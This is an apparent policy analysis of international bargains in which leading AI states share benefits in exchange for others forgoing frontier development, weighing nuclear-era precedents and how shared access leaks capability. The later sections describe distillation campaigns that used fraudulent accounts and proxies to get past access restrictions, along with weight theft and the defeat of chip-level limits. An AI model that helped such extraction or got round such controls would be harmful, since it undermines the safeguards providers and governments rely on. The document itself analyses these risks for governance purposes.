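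Even for chip importers, the penalty depends on how much the best chips matter. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that buyers cannot usefully stockpile them because each generation falls behind within a few years or even months. By contrast, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes some recent advances to better use of memory and to synthetic data, and notes that export controls did not stop Huawei from producing an advanced phone in 2023. It also argues that the race is now to spread AI through the economy as well as to build the best model first. O'Keefe concedes that Chips for Peace would be much weaker if China built an independent chip industry and did not join.

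The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have rationed advanced chips by country, sorting countries into tiers with different levels of access. The United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore, which were in the second tier, objected to having to stay at least a generation behind the frontier, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in 2025, two days before it was due to take effect (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). At the time, the Carnegie Endowment recommended keeping some form of tiers and using chips to strike deals with "geopolitical swing states".

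The administration's later offer, Pax Silica, is a partnership covering the AI supply chain from minerals to data centres. Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). That suggests real demand for a place in the American supply chain. But the three governments' objections to the second tier suggest that states might no longer want a place if they had to agree to stay behind in AI.

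### Paying for a coalition or for a lead

*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests two uses for benefits. One is to attract states to a coalition on safe AI, which Justen models on Chips for Peace. The other is to secure the American lead, which would leave time for safety work. The United States might do this by giving a competitor specialised AI models that are useful mainly for defence, in return for the competitor stopping certain high-risk development and promising not to steal model weights.

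Justen sorts what the United States could offer into four clusters, which he admits overlap.

- *Money and resources* include aid, energy, modern electricity grids, disaster insurance and access to AI investment funds.
- *Frontier AI* means mainly monitored access to advanced models. The supplier could limit the risk by offering an older model or one built for a single task, such as health care.
- *Seats at the table* let other states add to the tests that American models must pass, join safety research, or take part in discussions about what to build and release.
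- *National security* covers protection in a war, help against terrorism, and defences against missiles, cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also includes checkable promises not to build AI with certain offensive abilities.

The clusters require different amounts of trust. Justen observes that a recipient can easily tell whether it has received cash, and that the giver may find it hard to take back. A promise of protection is much harder to verify before the recipient needs it, as Ukraine discovered. A promise about how the supplier's AI will behave is even harder to verify. Patell and Guest consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, which are developers' documents setting out how their models should act. Other governments could read these, but they would still need evidence that the models followed them.

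Justen thinks China would stop developing extremely advanced AI only if the United States shared power. He suggests small, reversible steps in which China would halt its programme without dismantling it. North Korea's nuclear freeze worked this way and carried the same risk of a quick restart.

Offering benefits to secure a lead makes the commitment problem worse for the recipient, which also cannot make the United States use the lead to improve safety. Justen acknowledges that an American project might instead advance faster than its safety work.

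### Other terms, from chip sales to a general halt

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would work like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule on exports. An International AI Agency would check whether countries regulated frontier AI properly. Only countries that passed could buy state-of-the-art chips in large quantities. Belfield would start tracking the chips with a registry based on reports from only six companies.

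Belfield's plan gives a state permission to buy chips. Because the state pays for them, the seller profits from keeping the promise, which makes the offer more credible than a promise of aid. But a large stock of chips is most of what a state needs to build frontier AI, so the agreement suits states that will regulate development much better than states that are supposed to forgo it.

Belfield expects critics to call the agreement an unfair division between states that may have advanced chips and states that may not. He also expects smuggling, and resentment from China. He replies that export controls already create these problems, and that his agreement would at least give an excluded country a way back in. This is a fair reply as long as the controls would exist anyway. A country that can now buy chips freely would see the agreement as a new restriction.

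In their Oxford framework, Adan and colleagues start from the needs of countries that might otherwise miss AI's benefits. They ask what these countries need before they can use AI well, and they attach safety conditions to what is shared. Their aim is wider access, so the framework is not really an offer of compensation for forgoing frontier AI development. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* describes an idea from a related workshop, which is to treat datasets and models as public infrastructure, modeled on India's digital payment system.

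*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every country, including the United States and China, stop developing AI far more capable than people. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that fears such AI would cause human extinction. The draft agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Anyone who owns more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so an unmonitored cluster of that size would need at least about two years to reach the training limit.

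The main benefit to a laggard state under this draft is that the leading states stop too. The draft gives little more than a sentence to security and access to AI infrastructure as possible inducements, and relies instead on nonproliferation and enforcement. States outside the agreement would get no AI chips and could face sanctions. MIRI's *Summary* says that members could, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence.

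If everyone halts, the leader does not pull further ahead each year, so the laggard has one less reason to fear a broken promise. But Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. In an example from Gan, where compute keeps growing, two rivals can sustain a pause only through month 18.9, because a secret project would need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. Tracking every new chip, as the draft requires, might extend that period considerably.

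*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* reverses the usual roles by having middle powers act together to make the leading states stop developing it, using trade restrictions that could grow into full economic isolation. The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of both the world's GDP and its population. The agreement offers states the advantages of trading inside the coalition but does not rely on compensation.

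The most detailed proposal of 2026 is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that describes a deal called Plan A. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by one of the scenario's contributors, explains that the United States and China would locate about 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips and put them in data centres that both could inspect. They would then raise a common limit on AI capability.

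Other countries would enter Plan A as observers with almost no voting power. They would follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. The post calls this "a nice gesture" and says it is not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. Spaniel's model implies roughly the same for states with no programme to give up. The observers would also have little reason to count on these benefits, since their cooperation matters so little to the two states providing them. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain, and those countries should be able to ask for more.

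One of Plan A's principles is that companies in several countries should reach comparable levels of capability, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's leader. The plan therefore does not ask China to stay behind. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions most likely to attract China are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse.

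Two other proposals concern institutions more than payments. In May 2026, OpenAI supported an American-led governance body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for international coordination on compute, data, algorithms and chips. It uses the IAEA as a precedent for monitoring and the World Trade Organization as a model for rules on fair access.

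| Proposal | What a joining state does | What it receives | If it refuses or breaks the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Regulates frontier AI and helps to deny it to non-members | Its choice of model access, computing capacity, training or cash | Loses access to frontier chips, cloud computing and models |
| *Sharing the AI Windfall* | Adopts safety rules or, if a rival, stops some high-risk development | A mix of the four clusters; probably power sharing for closing a major programme | Could face sanctions or lose a deposit |
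| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Regulates frontier AI to a certified standard and tracks chips | Permission to buy advanced chips in quantity | Cannot buy them until it complies |
| Oxford framework (Adan and colleagues) | Prepares to use AI and accepts conditions of safety | Redistributed gains, technology and training | Still gets no dangerous capabilities, like everyone else |
| Draft agreement on superintelligence (Scher and colleagues) | Stops large training runs and some research; accepts monitoring | A halt by the leaders too; continued use of existing AI; possibly security and infrastructure | Loses chips; faces sanctions and, in the last resort, attack |
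| Middle-power agreement (*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*) | Accepts verification and joins in trade penalties | Trade with other members | Faces restrictions that can grow into economic isolation |
| Plan A (*Introducing Plan A*), for observer states | Follows the common rules with almost no vote | Data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth | Depends on the United States and China for new chips |

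*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and finds three main incentives for joining: a place in a joint research project, a share of AI resources, and trade. It cites earlier research that found treaties more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and included enforcement. This finding favours Belfield's approach over aid, though a treaty about chip sales would differ from the commercial treaties in that research.

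### The charge of dependence

Wiaterek and Snoeij warn that sharing can create dependence, a risk that applies to most of these offers. A state that gives up its own programme and uses American models has to accept American prices, rules and foreign policy, or lose access to the models. Wiaterek and Snoeij also say that benefit sharing is often discussed as a way to strengthen American dominance, and that poorer countries increasingly have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

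They also point to a poor record in other fields. Under several international agreements, countries that provide genetic material for medical research are supposed to share in the results, but they usually fail to get the benefits, including products for use in pandemics. Once they have handed over the material, they have little left to bargain with. A state that had closed its AI programme would be in much the same position.

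One reply is that countries without frontier AI already depend on foreign suppliers, and an agreement would at least give them terms to appeal to. I think this reply works for a country that was never going to build its own models, but a state with a real programme would take on a dependence it does not have now.

Recipients can reduce the risk by asking for benefits that outlast the relationship, such as training, or by using several suppliers, as the Emirates did for nuclear fuel. Dennis and colleagues note that some advocates see benefit sharing as a way to help more countries develop their own AI. That goal conflicts with offering countries benefits to forgo development. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that middle powers could build competitive frontier models by pooling their compute. A country that believed this would want large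 benefits in return for not taking part.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, raise a moral difficulty for any conditional offer. They argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, partly because inventions draw on knowledge built up by people everywhere, and partly because nobody chooses where to be born. If they are right, a leading state that offers medical AI in exchange for a political concession is attaching a condition to something it already owes. But a country can benefit from the technology without building frontier AI, so the argument counts more against withholding essential benefits as a punishment than against limits on development.

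### Who sets the terms and the price

The countries that would receive the benefits have had little part in writing most of these plans. O'Keefe addresses *Chips for Peace* to the United States and its allies, although he wants recipients "in the driver's seat" when members decide what to share. Scher and colleagues would begin with an executive council of the United States and China, arguing that a small group can change the agreement quickly. That may be sensible in an emergency, but it gives other countries reason to doubt that the council will protect their share.

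The Oxford workshop included experts from richer and poorer countries. Governments also have a forum in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It met in Geneva in July 2026 with co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Such a dialogue lets recipients state their terms but cannot make a leading state accept them.

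None of the plans in the table specifies how much a laggard state would receive. O'Keefe says that nobody is close to knowing what an attractive and just arrangement would look like, and he warns that arms control bodies have long struggled to get funding. The Carnegie Endowment expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026. A 1 per cent levy on that spending would raise $6.7 billion, more than 60 times the yearly target of the IAEA's technical cooperation fund. Divided equally among 150 countries, it would give each about $45 million, which would be useful to a small, poor country but trivial to one with a frontier programme.

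It may be too early to set a fixed sum, since nobody knows how much AI will earn. Negotiators could agree on a formula instead. Justen suggests tying payments to the profits of an index of AI companies, so the payments would grow with the industry.

### Who could make the companies deliver

The American government failed some of the customers it had guaranteed fuel, even though it owned the enrichment plants. In AI, companies own the models and most of the data centres. Justen acknowledges that the gains may stay with these companies, leaving the government with little to offer beyond extra tax revenue. The companies also have limited commercial reasons to provide the benefits themselves because, as Wiaterek and Snoeij point out, they see poorer markets as unprofitable and risky.

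A government could buy the services and give them away, but in the United States that would require money from Congress, as the oil for North Korea did. It could also use its legal powers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* lists several that might apply to frontier AI companies, including export rules, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and the Defense Production Act. Export rules and emergency powers are better suited to stopping a company from serving foreigners than to making it serve them. The Defense Production Act is more promising because it lets the president require companies to fill certain government contracts before other orders, and its definition of national defence includes some infrastructure aid to foreign countries. Someone would still have to pay the company, and supplying foreign governments with AI for decades would greatly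 stretch the Act's authority.

Congress could require companies to contribute, perhaps as a condition of a licence to build or export frontier AI. A law would bind them more firmly than a president's promise, though a later Congress could change it, as the 1978 Act changed the terms for Tarapur. Companies could also bind themselves. In 2020 O'Keefe and several colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Such a pledge could pay for benefits, but it would not oblige a company to keep giving a particular country access to its models.

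A recipient could instead sign a supply contract with the company and sue if the service stopped. The contract would help if the company had left for a better customer. But if the company's government had ordered it to stop, the company would usually have a good defence, and the recipient would have little prospect of compensation.

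## Which AI benefits can be shared without transferring capability

Most of these proposals assume that a leading state can share what AI produces while keeping the means of producing it. Nuclear suppliers did something similar when they sold reactor fuel but kept the enrichment plants. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, commercial reactor fuel typically contains less than 5 per cent uranium-235 and cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. However, this fuel is closer to bomb material than that percentage suggests.

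### How close reactor fuel is to bomb material

An enrichment plant splits uranium into an enriched product and a depleted waste. The Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium Production* gives the formula for the work this takes, in separative work units:

work = W × V(w) + P × V(p) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln((1 − x)/x)

F, P and W are the kilograms of feed, product and waste, and f, p and w are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The function V is zero for an even mixture of uranium-235 and uranium-238, and it grows as the share of either isotope rises above half. The formula therefore measures how much sorting the plant has done.

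Suppose the feed is natural uranium with 0.711 per cent uranium-235 and the waste contains 0.3 per cent. Making one kilogram at 4 per cent then takes 9 kilograms of natural uranium and 5.28 units of enrichment work. Making one kilogram at 90 per cent takes 218 kilograms and 193 units. A state that starts from 4 per cent fuel needs about 27.1 kilograms of it for each kilogram at 90 per cent. The supplier has already done 27.1 × 5.28, or 143, units of work to make that fuel, which is 74 per cent of the 193 units needed when starting from natural uranium.

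This calculation assumes that the state's own waste still contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235, so a plant can reuse it as feed. If the state strips its waste down to 0.3 per cent, it needs less fuel but does more of the work itself, and the supplier's share falls to 66 per cent.

| Uranium-235 in the starting material | Share of the work already done, if the waste stays at 0.711% | The same, if the waste goes down to 0.3% |
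|---|---|---|
| 4% | 74% | 66% |
| 5% | 78% | 71% |
| 20% | 92% | 90% |
| 60% | 98% | 98% |

Published figures agree. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also puts 20 per cent uranium at about 90 per cent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, uses a slightly higher target of 93 per cent enrichment and calculates that producing 5 per cent fuel takes 71 per cent of the effort. He estimates that Iran had put about 55,000 units of work into the 440 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium it held before the American strikes of June 2025. Raising all of it to 93 per cent would take only about 1,500 more units.

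By Holdren's figures, a large reactor uses about 20 tonnes of fuel a year, enough feed for roughly 40 bombs of 25 kilograms each. A state with that much fuel can waste some of it, which reduces the remaining work further. Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard (2004), in *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors*, calculate that starting from reactor fuel cuts the size of the enrichment plant a bomb-maker needs by a factor of five; a smaller plant is also easier to hide.

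Few customers could take advantage of this, because most had no plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. Bunn (2021), in *Perspectives on proliferation-resistance (and terror-resistance)*, notes that only a few states without nuclear weapons can do either, and that no state has ever built a bomb with material from a safeguarded facility. Iraq came closest when, after invading Kuwait in 1990, it began a crash programme to make one bomb from the highly enriched fuel of its inspected research reactors. Inspection and the shortage of enrichment plants thus did more to prevent proliferation than the fuel itself did. These protections are vulnerable to a secret plant. According to the preface to the report by Gilinsky and colleagues, inspectors reviewed their camera tapes in Iran only every 90 days, which was long enough to divert fuel and make a first weapon.

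Bunn would judge a nuclear technology by how much it cuts the time and cost of a weapons programme and how much harder it makes the programme to detect, not only by whether its material could go straight into a bomb. Most weapons programmes since civil nuclear energy became common have drawn heavily on the civil sector for technology, trained people and cover when buying equipment, as India's did with the CIRUS reactor. The same criteria suit AI benefits, because hardly any are finished weapons but many save time.

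### The benefits in order of risk

The table ranks nine kinds of benefit, roughly from the least capability transferred to the most. The order can depend on what the recipient already has.

| Benefit | What the recipient can do with it | What it keeps after leaving the deal | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Buy anything on sale, including chips and engineers | Whatever it has received | No AI knowledge, but it can pay for a programme |
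| Finished products, such as medicines | Treat patients | Its stocks, and any licence to manufacture | Almost nothing about the model that found them |
| Narrow models | Do one kind of task, such as reading scans | The model, if it holds the weights | Harmful uses close to the intended one |
| Older general models, hosted | Do most office work and much programming | What it made with them | Some of their abilities, through distillation |
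| The latest models, hosted | Do the most advanced work, including research | What it made with them | Stronger abilities, and help with AI research |
| Compute for running models only | Serve a large population, or run many copies at once | What it made with it | Training disguised as ordinary use |
| Chips with built-in limits | Run models at home and train small ones | The chips, until they are out of date | Full use of the chips, if engineers defeat the limits |
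| Weights of a frontier model | Run, copy and retrain it without permission | Everything | Copies to other countries, with the safeguards removed |
| Training know-how | Build its own models, given enough chips | Everything | Anything its engineers can teach others |

The risk of sharing money depends on what frontier AI costs. Dennis and colleagues report an estimate that OpenAI used $78 million worth of compute to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. A country receiving $45 million a year from a 1 per cent levy on American compute spending could have saved that much in under two years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, $78 million would fall to about $1 million in four years. Frontier models now cost far more than GPT-4 did, so the payments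 would not be enough to train one, but they could pay for abilities that were at the frontier a few years earlier.

Medicines are probably the easiest benefit to share without transferring AI capability. A factory can make a drug without the AI system that discovered it, so a licence to manufacture keeps its value even if the two governments fall out. To encourage AI applications that poorer countries need, Dennis and colleagues suggest prizes and advance purchase commitments, in which a buyer promises to pay for a product before it exists. But a government that wants AI for its army or its software industry will not close a programme in return for medicines.

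*Sharing the AI Windfall* favours narrow models partly because general ones are harder to evaluate. A supplier could hand over the weights of a model that predicts crop disease, which the recipient could then keep using. But a model's subject matters more than its narrowness, because a model that designs proteins for medicines might also help to design harmful proteins.

An older general model is useful for a wider range of work. Justen suggests sharing models one to three generations behind the frontier. These might still be better than anything on public sale if governments had restricted the latest systems. But the offer has little value if the recipient can download a Chinese model of similar quality for free.

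Hosted access gives the supplier the most ways to adjust what it shares. The supplier can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter the answers, and monitor use as it happens or audit it later. It can also slow the model down or limit how many copies run at once. These measures work as long as the weights stay on servers the supplier controls. A recipient may want the servers in its own territory for privacy or speed, which would make the weights easier to steal.

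### Compute, and limits built into chips

Compute is harder to restrict because the same chips can run models and train them. Barnett observes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of a few can run one copy of it. But serving a whole country might take thousands of chips, which could also train a fairly capable model. Because a limit on the number of chips cannot separate the two uses, the supplier has to know how the chips are being used.

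That is much easier if the supplier keeps the chips and rents them out. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) argues that cloud companies can check who their customers are and stop large training runs, whereas a company that has sold its chips can't control how they are used. Some cloud services give customers direct control of the hardware, which Dennis and colleagues consider useful for developing new kinds of model, while others offer only ready-made tools for building applications. A state that has agreed not to develop frontier AI should not need direct control of the hardware, though it may have other scientific uses for it.

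Chips sold to one country can end up in another. AI Frontiers quotes estimates that between tens and hundreds of thousands of chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Companies can also rent chips that stay abroad. Chinese companies including ByteDance and Alibaba have rented large amounts of American computing power in Malaysia and elsewhere in south-east Asia. Of 103 Chinese models whose hardware AI Frontiers discusses, 100 were trained on American chips. A recipient that kept its own promise not to build frontier AI could still rent its chips to someone who had made no such promise.

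Engineers have proposed several limits that would stay with a chip after its sale:

- *A location check.* The chip exchanges signals with trusted servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometres away. A smuggled chip would fail the test.
- *A limit on training.* The chip refuses to take part in training runs above a certain size, or communicates too slowly with other chips for thousands of them to work as one.
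- *A licence.* The chip works fully only while it holds a digital permit, which the supplier renews every few weeks or months.

All three face an opponent that owns the chip, can take it apart and can practise on as many copies as it has bought. Barnett thinks a location check would have to be always on and resistant to tampering, so that the chip stops working if its location cannot be verified. He says work on monitoring what chips do is at an early stage and must get beyond prototypes to withstand attack by a state. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras in the data centre could cover some of the weaknesses. In January 2025 Dennis and colleagues also thought hardware limits needed substantial research, so an agreement signed soon could not safely depend on them alone.

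The licence has a different drawback, which is that the supplier could still switch off chips that a country bought because it did not trust hosted access. Dennis and colleagues mention adaptable limits, which could change as people learn more about AI's risks. A recipient would reasonably ask who decides the changes, and whether the supplier could tighten the limits during a trade dispute.

### Weights and know-how

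Sharing a frontier model's weights transfers capability, because the weights already contain the ability that was expensive to create. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive. A recipient with suitable chips could retrain the model to remove its refusals. If the recipient later left the agreement, it could say it had deleted the weights, but Barnett considers verified deletion an unsolved problem. Training leaves many copies on different machines, and no inspector can show that nobody has kept another one.

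Know-how belongs at the bottom of the table because it goes out of date more slowly than a model and helps in building the next one. Bunn thinks civil nuclear energy's largest contribution to weapons programmes has probably been expertise and infrastructure, ahead of material. Training people to *use* AI in hospitals or tax offices, however, teaches them little about building frontier models. Joint safety research is harder to place, because a scientist who learns how to examine a frontier model for dangerous behaviour also learns something about how its makers trained it.

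Dennis and colleagues point out that know-how is of limited use without chips. The reverse is also true, so the total package matters more than any single item in it. A government might receive money under one programme, research training under another and cloud computing from a company that takes part in neither. Each supplier could truthfully say that it had not transferred the means to build frontier AI. India's nuclear bomb similarly drew on a reactor, published chemistry and foreign training.

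### Distillation

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A developer sends a strong model many thousands of questions or tasks, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own systems to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is also the main way that abilities can leak through hosted access, since it doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights.

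Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the best evidence of the scale of distillation. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported in February that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, although it did not sell access in China. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*, the laboratories reached Claude through proxy services and concentrated on abilities such as programming and multi-step reasoning. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee about similar activity by DeepSeek employees, who had found ways around its access restrictions.

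Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and the number of exchanges does not show how much their models improved. Another model's answers are also of little help to a developer that lacks a fairly good model of its own and the compute to train it. But the episode shows that engineers can still use a hosted model when its provider refuses to serve their country.

A benefit-sharing agreement would make distillation easier to hide. The accounts in the Anthropic case averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, and the company noticed them because their requests differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus. A recipient government would have genuine accounts and a good reason to use them heavily. If 10 million of its citizens each sent two requests a day, they would pass 16 million exchanges on the first day. A government that wanted training data would not need to write its own questions,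 because it could keep copies of what its hospitals, schools and ministries asked and what the model replied.

The supplier can guard against distillation by limiting bulk use, hiding the model's intermediate reasoning and looking for requests that cover a subject too systematically. Unlike DeepSeek, a recipient inside an agreement also has something to lose if the supplier catches it. How much this deters the recipient depends on how valuable the access is and whether a distilled copy would be good enough to replace it. Distilled models may also lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic warned that foreign laboratories could pass capabilities without those safeguards on to military and surveillance systems.

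### Theft of weights

A thief who takes the weights gets the whole model at once. An ordinary connection of one gigabit a second could carry a terabyte in a little over two hours. A data centre can defend itself by limiting how much data leaves it, since a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. Barnett cites work from 2026 showing that aggressive compression makes theft easier, which weakens this defence. He also points out that a developer could extract the weights from its own secure hardware more easily than an outsider could. A government in an AI bargain might therefore secretly keep a model it had promised to give up.

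Sharing weights with a few trusted partners is an unreliable compromise. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. LLaMA was not dangerous, and a government would presumably protect a frontier model better than academics protected LLaMA. But a government is also a more attractive target, and the supplier has to trust the security of every country that holds a copy. Barnett thinks authorities might stop weights from spreading further if only a small group had received them, though they would find it extremely difficult to confirm that nobody had made another copy.

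Several benefits would make a model's weights easier to steal, such as hosting the model on servers inside the recipient country or letting foreign experts examine it in detail before its release. The supplier can reduce the risk from the experts' access by having them run tests through a monitored connection, though this limits what they can discover.

### Help with AI research

Hosted models can also help a recipient build its own models. A capable system can write training code, find errors in it, suggest experiments, analyse the results, and produce practice problems for another model to learn from. The recipient can get this help without having a copy of the system. Barnett reports that AI companies are racing to automate AI research, and he warns that running a model good enough at it could bring rapid progress without another large training run.

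This leak is the hardest of the three to block without reducing the benefit. A hospital that wants software to sort X-ray images will ask many of the same questions as a laboratory improving a language model. The supplier could refuse all requests about machine learning, but that would withhold one of the most useful things the model can do for a country's industry. It could allow only small projects, but a laboratory can split a large project into small requests and spread them over many accounts.

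The effect also lasts after access ends. If two years of help had made a recipient's training methods three times as efficient, it would keep that improvement and be better able to develop frontier AI alone than when it signed. That reassures the recipient but defeats part of the supplier's purpose. The size of the gain is uncertain. A country with few chips could not test many of the ideas, and the leading state's researchers would have the same model or, more likely, a newer version.

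Running many copies of a model at once makes the problem worse. A ministry needs a model that answers its staff promptly, while an automated research programme might use thousands of copies day and night. Limits on speed and on the number of copies are therefore more promising than filters on subject matter, because they would severely restrict a research programme but hardly affect an ordinary office. However, a country with millions of users would need a high total limit, and a hidden research programme could use part of it.

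### Cyber defence

*Sharing the AI Windfall* lists help with cybersecurity among the defensive technologies that a leading state could give even to a rival. The offer is attractive because every government has software to protect, and better protection in one country need not threaten another. But a tool that finds flaws in software also helps attackers, who can use it to find flaws that others have not yet repaired. Dennis and colleagues mention AI-enabled cyberattacks among the dangers of spreading the means to develop advanced AI, and a hosted tool for finding flaws could enable some of the same attacks even without those means.

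The supplier could keep the tool and share only its results, by scanning the recipient's systems and sending back fixes. This transfers much less capability, but it requires the recipient to show a foreign power the software that runs its ministries and power stations, and to trust that the supplier reports every flaw it finds. A rival is unlikely to agree to that for its military networks. The supplier might instead fix widely used public software and give everyone the new version, which would benefit the recipient without revealing its secrets. But every other country would get the same protection, so the offer would give the recipient little reason to sign an agreement.

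Sharing cyber tools can also undermine other parts of a bargain. The same skills that find flaws in a bank's network could help a recipient steal the supplier's model weights. If the leading state relies on its intelligence services to discover a secret AI programme, even purely defensive help will make that programme harder to find, because the recipient's networks will be better protected.

### Whether AI has a weapons-grade line

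The nuclear bargain let states have reactor fuel but not bomb material. Hatz and a co-author, in their series on Atoms for Peace, doubt that an AI bargain could work the same way, because AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material and nobody can yet reliably verify that an advanced system is safe. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison more thoroughly. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can obtain, such as plutonium or enriched uranium. AI chips come closest, but people smuggle them, Chinese companies may learn to make equally good ones, and better algorithms reduce how many a developer needs.

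AI Frontiers also argues that even an old, crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually as it improves.

The legal boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium is 20 per cent, and someone who reaches it has already done about nine-tenths of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade. Although this line was partly a convention, governments could build a regime around it because they could count the material and inspect the plants. Chips are harder to count than AI optimists sometimes suggest, but they are large purchases from very few manufacturers. Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy cites Baker, who studied how arms control treaties verify compliance. He thinks verifying AI agreements could become no harder than what governments have managed with nuclear weapons, if they concentrate on hardware and prepare the methods in advance.

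The critics are still right that AI has no physical safety limit like the one for uranium. Uranium enriched to 4 per cent cannot explode however much of it a country collects, but a model just below an agreed threshold works almost as well as one just above it, and its owner may be able to improve it by retraining it or letting it run for longer. Negotiators therefore have to choose a threshold themselves and keep checking that it is in the right place.

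Hatz and her co-author would draw the line at dangerous capabilities. Under the *if-then commitments* they examine, development may continue until tests detect an ability the parties have agreed to treat as a trigger, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon. This suits benefit sharing well because it targets the danger and leaves harmless uses alone, so the supplier could share any model that stayed below the trigger. But the tests have to be good, and Barnett notes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that nobody knows what a model will be able to do before training it. A recipient would also worry that if the leading state writes and runs the tests, it can declare a model too dangerous to share whenever sharing becomes inconvenient.

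The alternative is to limit training compute, which inspectors can measure without judging what a model can do. Barnett supports the approach of Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. By his own figures, though, such a limit would quickly become less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run at the limit will produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ operations at the start. If they become 60 times as efficient each year, the equivalent figure is 3.6 × 10²⁷. Developers may also learn to spread one large run over many small sites that nobody monitors.

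For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training. In most benefit-sharing offers the leading state would continue its research, and if its companies published their discoveries or failed to keep them secret, the laggard could build more capable systems within the same limit. The parties could lower the limit every year, but the laggard would then be giving up more each year for the same payment. Or they could leave the limit unchanged and accept that the laggard will advance some distance behind the leader. A leading state that mainly wants to preserve its lead might accept that, but one that fears a particular dangerous capability could not, because the laggard would eventually reach it.

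AI Frontiers argues against comparing AI to nuclear weapons because AI's value increases gradually with capability. This makes sharing easier in one respect, since a model a year behind the frontier can still do a great deal of valuable work, whereas half a bomb is useless. It also means that a leak need not ruin an agreement. If distillation brings a trailing state three months closer to the frontier, the leading state loses three months of its lead. This reasoning fails if a future breakthrough gives the first country to reach it a lasting advantage, which AI Frontiers concedes might happen. Even a few months could then matter enormously, and negotiators might not see the breakthrough coming.

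Whether a benefit is safe to share therefore depends heavily on the recipient's own computing capacity. Distilled answers and research advice are of limited use to a country with hosted access but no large data centres, because it has nowhere to train a large model. Its position is roughly that of a country that buys reactor fuel but has no enrichment plant. A country with the same access and 100,000 chips could use those answers and advice to train a model of its own. The supplier could give the first country newer models under lighter supervision, and should expect the second to want something more valuable.

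### The power to cut access off

The benefits that are safest for the supplier to share are often the least reliable for the recipient. Hosted access protects the supplier because it can end the service within minutes if it discovers distillation or a secret training programme. But it could also end the service over a trade dispute, or because a new president dislikes the agreement. If the supplier delivers model weights instead, it cannot take them back. Delivery makes its promise fully credible but leaves it with nothing to withhold if the recipient resumes its own programme, a problem Canada also faced with India once the CIRUS reactor was running.

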